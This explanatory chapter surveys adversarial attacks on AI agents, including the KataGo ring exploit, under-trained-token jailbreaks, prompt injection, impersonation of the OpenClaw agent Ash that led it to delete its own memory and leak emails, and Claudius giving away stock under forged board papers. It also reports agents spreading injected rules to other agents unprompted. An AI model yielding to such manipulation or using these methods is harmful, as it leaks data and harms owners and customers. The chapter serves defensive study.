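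The sumo result is weak evidence, since a limp wrestler presumably falls and loses before the victim has to do anything. You Shall Not Pass is a better comparison because a blocker on the ground can still win. The trained blocker usually did, while the random and motionless ones almost never did. In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games. But a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so that figure includes penalties the kicker would have missed against anyone.

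Gleave and colleagues also measured how unusual the victim's internal signals became, using a statistical model fitted to its signals during normal play. The adversarial opponents produced the most unusual signals, but the random opponent was close behind and almost harmless. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the attacker's success. The adversarial opponents had learned through training to create the particular strange positions that the victim handled badly.

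An unfamiliar opponent can do more harm if the victim's training was narrow. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents learned a competitive game by playing only each other. After 8,000 games, one of them beat a randomly moving opponent 73.5% of the time, but after 12,000 games it won only 21.6% of the time. Each agent had adapted to the other's habits. Their win rates against each other stayed close to 50% throughout, so a developer who watched only those rates would have missed the drop. The victims in Gleave and colleagues' study could beat a range of opponents, which may be why randomly moving opponents had little effect on them.

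### A pass that lost the game

The simulated robots were far from expert, so it might have been that only mediocre agents had such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones don't move once placed. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A player may also pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

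KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. It usually combines the network with a search, which explores likely continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, each of which is roughly one position examined. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits per move, it is stronger than any human.

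The attacker had grey-box access, meaning it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output but couldn't read its weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies while searching for its own moves. The attacker's own network started from random weights, so against the full-strength program it would have lost nearly every game and learned slowly. The researchers therefore began with an earlier, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games.

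Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was overwhelmingly strong. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for empty areas that still had enemy stones in them, so the attacker's corner was enough to win.

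Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and in the other three it didn't pass and won. After its last move in every game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. If those estimates had been accurate, it would have lost about one of the 250. Its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

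A player who really was 134 points ahead could safely pass, so the fault lay in KataGo's estimate of the position. A neural network can judge such positions accurately, since the attacker's own network predicted that it would win 98.6% of the games and it won 98.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were too unlike those that came up in KataGo's self-play. To check that passing caused the losses, they stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games.

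### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against this altered KataGo, and the attacker found another weakness. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a closed ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually rescue the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere. When the attacker fills the last empty point, the attacker captures the whole ring and KataGo has lost.

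David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested why it misjudges rings. To judge whether a long group is safe, the network has to combine information from stones that lie far apart, and this information passes along the group. On a ring, it can travel all the way round and return to where it started, so the network may count the same empty points repeatedly. The group would then seem to have so many ways out that it looks impossible to capture.

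To test whether the ring mattered, the researchers changed one or two stones so that it was no longer closed. The change didn't affect who was ahead, which groups were safe or what the best next move was, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This supports the idea that the closed loop causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts points twice.

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Rings are rare in ordinary Go, but the attacker produced them consistently, even in games it lost.

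| Attack | KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | None | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Ring | None | 1,000 | 100% |
| Ring | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Ring | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Ring | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

All the results in the table are against KataGo without the ban on early passing. Later training on ring positions protected KataGo from this attacker, but not from a retrained version of it.

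### Other programs and human players

The attackers are weak Go players, even though they beat KataGo. A novice on the research team beat both of them, and the ring attacker played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a beginner's rank. Amateurs therefore beat an attacker that beats KataGo, although KataGo beats amateurs. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacker exploits a weakness in KataGo, because a program that was simply better at Go would beat the amateurs too.

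The ring attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, slightly above the 3% in FAR.AI's account. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was at a disadvantage because it still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go player and co-author of the paper, adapted the attack with more success, learning it from the game records and using it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by somebody unconnected with the research. Pelrine won again after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

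### Did the attacks depend on special conditions?

Some people suspected that KataGo passed early because it was following human custom. At the end of a game between people, the players agree which stones can't survive and remove them before counting. Under that custom, KataGo would have won the games in which it passed. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play. KataGo also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. (David Wu estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% counting games whose rules differed only in ways that shouldn't matter here.) So KataGo did lose under the rules it was given. But the passing attack shows only that it applied one scoring rule badly, and the attack wouldn't work under human rules. The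 ring attack, by contrast, captures stones in normal play, and Pelrine's games on the server took place under standard human conditions.

The passing attack was trained only against KataGo without search, and it became much less effective when KataGo searched. Its win rate fell to 15% once KataGo used 8 visits per move. A slower version, which simulated KataGo's search as well as its network, won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. By 32 visits, neither version worked. An operator could have removed this weakness by running KataGo with a normal amount of search.

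Search was much less effective against the ring attack. Even when KataGo searched ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home computers, the attacker won 36 of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%. More search did help KataGo. In ten positions where it had made the losing move after 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But when the attacker was trained against deeper search, the average gap between KataGo's last chance to save itself and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

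A harder objection to answer is that an opponent in a game has unusual freedom. A Go player can make well over a hundred moves and put a stone on almost any empty point, and this attacker had trained for about a million games against a frozen copy of its victim. The humanoid wrestlers had less freedom, because they had to stay upright, and were less successful. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

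### Bystanders, bargaining and bluffing

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker less freedom. It took no part in the victims' task and could influence them only by moving nearby. It had no access to the victims' reward function, so the researchers rewarded it for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victims and delay to their task. It also observed only part of the scene, so a second network estimated its reward from its observations so far.

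Peng and colleagues report that such bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II. In a driving simulator, the reductions were 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. Some of the reduction in driving may be obstruction rather than weakness exploitation, since a car that blocks every lane will delay any driver, however good its software. Gleave and colleagues had deliberately kept to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in driving.

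Language models can also lose to an opponent that has learned to take advantage of them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used games in which two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to be greedy. In one, the players say how many coins they want, and if the claims exceed the supply, each receives a share in proportion to its claim:

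$$\text{coins received} = \text{supply} \times \frac{\text{own claim}}{\text{sum of both claims}}$$

Suppose there are 10 coins. If both players ask for 5, each gets 5. If one asks for 10 and the other asks for 5, the first gets 6.7 and the second gets 3.3. A player who keeps asking for 5 will lose out in every round that the opponent asks for 10.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy in all three games. They could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, because it cooperated too readily. The players see each other's claims before the next round, so the victim can lose without misreading anything. The robot has a similar weakness when it correctly recognises the accomplice and stops anyway.

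Piche and colleagues also trained a model to cooperate with cooperative players and punish greedy ones. As in the attacks on the robots and KataGo, they froze the model and let an opponent train against it, but the opponent failed to exploit it. An attacker can study a fixed policy without it changing, but may still not find a weakness in it.

Two other studies used trained attackers as a test and found that some victims were much harder to exploit than others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze a set of agents and trained a new opponent against each one until the opponent stopped improving. An agent that had learned on its own was easier to exploit than almost all those that had learned against another player. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) ran a similar test on Solly, an agent that plays the bidding and bluffing game Liar's Poker. Against later versions of Solly, the trained opponent earned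 only about 0.25 units per round, while a player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. The opponent used a compact network because a frozen victim was expected to make the game simpler. A larger network might earn more.

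## Language-model agents and the text they read

KataGo's opponent could only place stones or pass, but someone who wants a language-model agent to fail can write any text, and the agent may read it in an email, on a web page or in another program's reply. Suppose the delivery company uses such an agent as its dispatcher. It reads customers' emails, looks up addresses online, checks messages from the robots and books deliveries. Someone could try to make the dispatcher fail by emailing it, without going near a robot.

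### Everything arrives as text

A language model works from one long sequence of tokens, its context, and repeatedly predicts the next token. At a given moment the dispatcher's context might be

$$x = (s, u, d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_k)$$

where $s$ is the company's standing instructions, $u$ is a request from a member of staff, and each $d_i$ is something the dispatcher has fetched, such as an email, a web page, a tool's output or one of its own notes. The company controls $s$ and $u$. A stranger may have written any of the rest.

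Most programs keep instructions and data apart. If somebody types "delete this file" into a spreadsheet cell, the spreadsheet displays the words, because it takes commands from elsewhere. A language model receives both in one sequence of tokens. The surrounding software puts markers between the parts of the context, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the model has learned only from examples how to treat the text that follows each one.

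OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, puts text from many sources into one context. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw loads an agent's operating instructions, its personality and its notes about its user from text files on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. Incoming emails and chat messages enter the same context.

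A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ different passages 100 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a developer could train on or test.

### Tokens the model barely learned

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary are unfamiliar to it. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. The usual method starts with very short pieces and repeatedly merges neighbouring ones, so a string that is common in that collection gets its own token. If the string hardly ever appears in the model's training text, the model gets almost no training on that token.

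The model looks up each token in a table that stores a list of numbers for it, called an embedding. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the one thing that may change it is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the model's numbers slightly each time. If each step shrinks the embedding $e$ by a fraction $c$, then after $T$ steps without the token

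$$e(T) = (1 - c)^T\, e(0)$$

With $c = 0.00001$, less than 1% of the original length remains after 500,000 steps, so the model receives almost no information about which string it has read.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used signs like this to search for under-trained tokens. They prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary, one token at a time, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

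Their results also support the explanation. In one version of GPT-2, they confirmed 49 of 999 suspect tokens. They confirmed 200 of 999 in GPT-J, which other developers trained on different text but with GPT-2's tokenizer. They confirmed only 10 of 993 in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same collection of text.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten openly available models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it, and count its characters. On average, the models failed at least one of these tests on 14.88% of tokens. This is far higher than Land and Bartolo's figure, but the two aren't comparable, because the tests here are broader and the models can repeat many of these tokens correctly. For 15% to 29% of these tokens, the models failed only the counting test.

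The failures affect practical tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 failing tokens for each of five models and tested them in questions about named things, copying tasks and code tasks. The models got at least one of the three tasks wrong for 70.7% of the tokens. One model described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but when the same name appeared without the space, it described a game about building forts. A dispatcher could make a similar mistake with a customer's username, and nobody reading the email would notice anything odd.

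Tang and colleagues repaired 85.1% of the failing tokens without changing the models. They replaced each bad token with a series of better-learned tokens that spell the same text, choosing the series by testing. The remaining failures include short tokens that cannot be split.

Unusual input can also get past safety training, which uses examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model may learn to recognise the usual forms of such requests and miss the same request in another form. When Tang and colleagues put badly learned tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. After the repair, which didn't change the wording of the requests, the rate fell to 6.1%. The request doesn't have to contain strange tokens. One agent that Shapira and colleagues tested refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when somebody asked it to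 forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number.

### Irrelevant text

An irrelevant sentence can cause a language model to answer wrongly, even if the sentence is easy to read. Consider the question "A van sets out with 12 parcels and delivers 5. The depot opened 3 years ago. How many parcels are left?" The answer is 7. School arithmetic problems seldom include unneeded numbers, so a model that has learned from them to use every number may also subtract the 3 and answer 4.

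Long irrelevant passages can also dilute the relevant ones. At each step, a language model combines information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to 1. It computes a relevance score $z_i$ for each token and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the token that matters scores 5 and all the others score 0. It gets about 60% of the weight among 100 others, but only 1.5% among 10,000. A model that has learned to score it 15 would still put 99.7% of the weight on it among 10,000 others, and real models run many such calculations in parallel. So length alone need not cause an error. An attacker would look for text that is irrelevant to the task but that the model scores highly.

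In 2025, Kumar, Roh and colleagues planted irrelevant text of this kind in the form of decoy puzzles. The puzzles slowed models down, but the models still answered correctly, so a tester who records only right and wrong answers would miss the effect.

### Instructions hidden in data

In prompt injection, a model treats planted text as an instruction. The attack exploits the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in the text the model reads. For example, a staff member might ask the dispatcher only to book a delivery from an email. The email contains the delivery address, but also a request to send its writer the day's list of customers. If the dispatcher sends the list, it has followed an instruction from the wrong person, even though it may have understood the email correctly.

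This is hard to avoid because developers train models to follow instructions, and much of an agent's work involves acting on requests in documents. The dispatcher should follow "please deliver after six" in a customer's email, for example, so it can't ignore every request outside $s$ and $u$. It has to judge which requests fall within the task.

Current models usually resist attacks in the text they read. On a 2026 benchmark quoted by Schneier on Security, 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, though repeated attempts succeeded more often. Added safeguards also help. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, they cut an adaptive attacker's success rate on single attempts by about 70%.

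These rates describe an attacker targeting one agent. Someone who plants text on a popular web page may not care which agent follows it. If agents read the page 100,000 times and the attack works 0.2% of the time, it succeeds 200 times. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the benchmark's attacks and targets may differ from the planted text and the agents that read it.

### Does prompt injection depend on unfamiliar input?

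One could argue that prompt injection is out-of-distribution. Each sentence in the dispatcher's email may be ordinary, but the model's training data may have rarely included an instruction that appeared inside a document and conflicted with what the user wanted.

Some evidence, however, fits the view that an injection works better when it looks like normal business than when it looks strange. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher tried encoded text, instructions inside a picture, and imitations of configuration commands. The agent refused them all, including more than 14 variations on one approach. Another researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a document of rules for its chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added new rules in plain language. Ash refused to follow them about half the time.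 The researcher then reworded the rules, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Different people ran the two tests with different aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Training can also make planted instructions familiar to a model without fixing the fault. If a developer trains a model on thousands of them and some still succeed, unfamiliarity cannot be the reason. The software probably still has no reliable way to tell an instruction from data.

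Weakness exploitation is better defined by the agent's poor handling of an input, with unfamiliarity treated as one possible cause. A definition that required unfamiliar input would cover badly learned tokens but leave out much of prompt injection, which often uses ordinary language. Calling every badly handled input "unfamiliar" would include prompt injection, but the word would then not help explain why the attack works. Designs that isolate untrusted text identify it by its source, so they can cover a politely worded malicious email that a filter for strange text would pass.

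### False claims

Sometimes the dispatcher would be right to act on a message if what it said were true. Suppose someone writes that he is the depot manager and needs the gate code. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything the dispatcher can see, that the writer is an impostor. Giving an impostor the code costs the company $L$, and refusing the real manager costs it $C$. Complying has an expected cost of $qL$ and refusing one of $(1-q)C$, so the dispatcher should comply only if

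$$q < \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If $L$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 10, the dispatcher should comply only when the chance of an impostor is below about 1%. A false name or a forged letter makes $q$ look smaller. A false emergency makes $C$ look bigger, and if $C$ seems to be 1,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Language models may not do this calculation, but it shows why lies about identity work well with lies about urgency.

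If an impostor's message is identical to one the real manager would send, the dispatcher can't tell them apart by reading them and needs something the impostor can't copy, such as a verified account.

### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

Shapira and colleagues tested such attacks on working agents. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with permanent storage, email, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. The main results are eleven case studies, and the paper also describes several attacks that failed.

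A researcher who did not own the agent Ash obtained other people's emails from it. After an email of his had gone missing, he blamed Ash for a breach of privacy, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him a file with details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine that were unrelated to him. This is weakness exploitation because he used only conversation. It is hard to say how much the urgency contributed, since two other agents carried out most of a non-owner's requests without any such pressure.

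Ash also accepted a false identity. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, it relied on the name and tone and accepted the impostor as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the impostor renamed it and reassigned administrative access. This was weakness exploitation that led to tampering, which Ash carried out on itself. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one of them found this weakness. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would partly fix the problem on Discord but not on services without such an ID.

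A third case was mainly a resource attack. A researcher sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, and after the tenth the mail server stopped working properly. The attachments took up space whether or not the agent understood the emails. She had also asked two agents to remember their conversations with her. Each kept a file that grew with every exchange and didn't tell the owner. The growing files involve a weakness, because better software would have limited their size.

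Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, and one successful attack is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. They did not intend to measure failure rates, and because they did not record every failed attempt, readers can't calculate what share succeeded. The agents were also unusually exposed. The study gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' channels, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against, and let the agents use commands without restriction. An owner who followed the advice would have kept most of these researchers out. Many of the successful attacks involved Ash, which runs on Kimi K2.5, but researchers tried different things on different agents, so this doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 is easier to exploit than Claude.

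### A shop that gave away its stock

Customers had already spent months testing a shopkeeping agent in much the same way. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic staff, over Slack.

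Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, retrospective price cuts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It still refused requests for harmful substances, so its safety training worked even though its business judgement was poor. Claudius could understand an offer perfectly and still accept bad terms, like the model that kept asking for five coins while its opponent asked for ten.

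Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The developers gave Claudius tools that showed what each item had cost, and they required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. They added no defences against manipulation. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits the required checks with much of the improvement, but notes that staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

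Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for a new "CEO" agent, one employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for their choice. Claudius believed it, and after a further suggestion it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. The people running the trial had to step in.

Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions for three weeks. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, the older version was strict while only a handful of people used it. Nearly 70 journalists then joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it to hold a giveaway, and another cited a made-up company rule to get it to stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The newer version refused price cuts at first, but gave in when a journalist produced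 forged board papers that suspended the CEO agent's powers and all for-profit sales.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules more easily because its context had filled up with conversation. Dilution by irrelevant text would have that effect, but nobody checked by running the same trial with a shorter history. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made them too ready to please customers. Shapira and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a case in which a researcher used guilt to extract one concession after another from Ash. The newsroom's model had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude that Anthropic offers to the public.

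Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent, which received $100,000 and a company credit card and manages two human employees. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a test in which about 25 journalists from Fortune tried to mislead another Andon Labs agent, Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as approved. Vendo did better than Claudius did with the board papers, but the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, so it may have been refusing the goods as much as doubting the letter.

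Vendo did worse with honest customers. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the event. An attacker could cause the same errors by sending many reasonable requests. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubts humans could do much better than the original vending machine now does. Lichtenberg gives no figures to support this, and Petersson's company builds the agents.

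### Many copies of one model

If a thousand companies use dispatchers built on the same language model, a message that gets one dispatcher to give out a gate code by mistake may work on many of the others.

Suppose each of $n$ agents fails on a given message with probability $p$. The average number of failures is $np$, whether or not the agents tend to fail together. What changes is the spread:

$$\text{variance} = np(1-p)\,[\,1 + (n-1)\rho\,]$$

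Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. With 1,000 agents and $p = 0.01$, a message causes 10 failures on average. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so nearly every message causes between 0 and 20 failures. If they always fail together, 1 message in 100 makes all 1,000 agents fail and the rest cause no failures. An attacker can look for that message on his own copy of the model and then send it to everyone, so the average of 10 doesn't describe his attack.

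Shared weaknesses also make one agent less useful as a check on another. A reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the dispatcher would miss all of its errors, much as the Ariane rocket's standby unit failed along with the active one.

In Project Vend, the CEO agent was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic observes that the CEO agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect since both used the same underlying model.

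Agreement between copies can also give false confidence. A researcher emailed both of the Claude-based agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, pretending to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the email, and one counted the other's agreement as useful redundancy. But both had checked the story through that same Discord account, so if the warning had been true, the impostor could have reassured them both.

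These are single episodes, and neither study measured $\rho$. For most messages $\rho$ is probably well below 1, because copies of a model have different instructions and histories, and most systems generate text partly at random. But an attacker can look for messages that work despite those differences.

Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but models from different developers can share parts too. Land and Bartolo found a badly learned token, a text fragment beginning "SolidGold", in both GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, because both had inherited GPT-2's tokenizer. Agents can also pass a problem on directly. While the researcher's additions were in Ash's rules, Ash shared the link with other agents and explained the rules to them without being told to.

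## Vehicles, sensors and trading programs

Anyone with an email address can send text to a language-model agent, which receives every character as written. An attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign has much less control over the input, because the car's camera sees the sign from a changing distance and angle and in varying light and weather. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attack on a moving car has to keep working through all these changes. Many self-driving systems also combine cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by laser, so a trick that fools the camera may fail against the other sensors. Attackers have still caused failures on the street and in markets, in one case using only a traffic cone.

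### Altered road signs

Developers of sign-reading software assume that marks a driver would ignore won't change what the software reads. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested this by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They wanted a neural network to read it as a 45 mph speed limit. A pattern calculated for one photograph would probably stop working when the camera moved, so they looked for a pattern that worked on average across many:

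$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim V}\big[\,J(f(x + T_x(M\delta)),\, y^*)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and $M$ confines it to a few patches on the sign. $V$ is a collection of views of the sign, and $T_x$ fits the stickers to the sign's position in view $x$. $J$ is small when the network $f$ gives the attackers' chosen label $y^*$. The last two terms keep the pattern small and penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

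The network gave the label the researchers wanted for every picture taken with a stationary camera at various distances and angles. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the network gave that label in 84.8% of the frames they checked. This is good evidence that stickers can still cause the wrong label when the viewing distance and angle change. But the researchers knew the network's weights, and the network only classified pictures and did not control a car.

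*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested the attack on a commercial system whose internals the researchers could not see. They printed full-size speed-limit signs with changes designed to be hard for people to notice. The study reports that the signs consistently fooled the car's sign reader in real driving, and claims that this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

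Later tests showed that such results don't carry over well from one system to another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) was the first large-scale study to try published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is a common design called spatial memorisation, in which the system remembers a sign it has recognised at a particular place instead of starting afresh with each camera frame.

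Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose the car gets $n$ independent looks at a sign and remembers anything it recognises once. If an attack hides a real sign from each look with probability $p$, and the car recognises a fake sign in each look with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

An attack's success rate per frame can give the wrong idea of what a whole car will do. Over 20 independent frames, an attack that hides a sign in 85% of frames keeps it hidden throughout only 4% of the time. A fake sign that the car recognises in just 10% of frames is recognised at least once 88% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones look alike, and a system may require several sightings before it accepts a sign.

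### Traffic cones and a power cut

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began using traffic cones to disable driverless taxis run by Cruise and Waymo. State regulators were about to vote on letting both companies expand. The protesters waited for a car to stop and put a cone on its bonnet. NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) reports that the car then stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. Waymo called the protests vandalism. The regulators approved the expansion that August.

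The cars' designers probably assumed that a car should stop if there was an unexplained object on its bonnet, and that this would rarely happen. News reports and the protesters' videos are strong evidence that the method worked repeatedly, but they don't give a success rate.

The cone did not disable the motor or battery, so the car could have driven away. Stopping may still have been right, because a cone that slides off at 30 mph could hit a cyclist. The weakness was that the car could not lift the cone off, as a human driver would, and so could not resume its journey without a person on the spot.

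On 20 December 2025 Waymo's cars stalled without any attacker. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

According to Waymo's account, published a few days later, the cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it moved. During the outage, many cars sent requests at about the same time, and the answers came late. The system had been built on a false assumption about the number of simultaneous requests. In a hypothetical case where 60 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 40, the backlog grows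 by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. A precaution that normally takes seconds can therefore block a junction during an outage.

In both episodes the cars would not continue without human help, which was slow to come. The protesters had to walk up to each car with a cone, so the number they stopped depended on how many people took part. The power cut affected cars across the city at once, because they all followed the same rule and relied on the same staff. An attacker who caused such a rush of requests on purpose would need two labels under the earlier test for attacks that drain supplies, because he would be using up the staff's time and exploiting a rule that makes the cars depend on them. He wouldn't have to cut the power if he could find an easier way to make many cars request confirmation.

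Waymo has said it set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early operations and is now revising them for a larger fleet. That account comes from the company whose cars stalled, and outsiders can't use it to check the number of requests or the waiting times.

### Generating difficult traffic

Developers would rather find such situations in a simulator than on a public road. Uesato and colleagues searched for dangerous starting conditions in simulation. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021), Liu, Mu and colleagues instead trained some of the other cars in traffic to make the tested car crash.

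An attacker rewarded for every crash would soon learn to swerve into the tested car. That teaches the developer nothing, because no driving program can avoid every car that rams it. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the attackers 10 points when the tested car had a collision, and took away 10.5 points whenever an attacker changed lane or accelerated or braked harder than a set limit. An attacker that caused a crash with such a move lost half a point overall, so it would have done better to drive along quietly. (The attackers also got a small reward based on distance, which sped up their training.)

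Under these rules, the attackers had to cause crashes by driving gently in their own lanes. In one typical result, a car in front slows slightly. The tested car should slow down too, but it changes lanes and hits another vehicle.

Liu and colleagues tested four driving programs. Two used value iteration, a planning method that works out the best action for each state of a simplified traffic model. One of the two was a "robust" version meant to be safer. The other two programs, PPO and D3QN, were trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded.

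| Tested program | Highway, one attacker | Highway, two attackers | Merging, one attacker | Merging, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 47.9% | 76.1% | 20.2% | 77.2% |
| Robust value iteration | 47.1% | 74.6% | 32.3% | 81.4% |
| PPO | 1.9% | 2.3% | 0% | 3.2% |
| D3QN | 13.6% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 13.0% |

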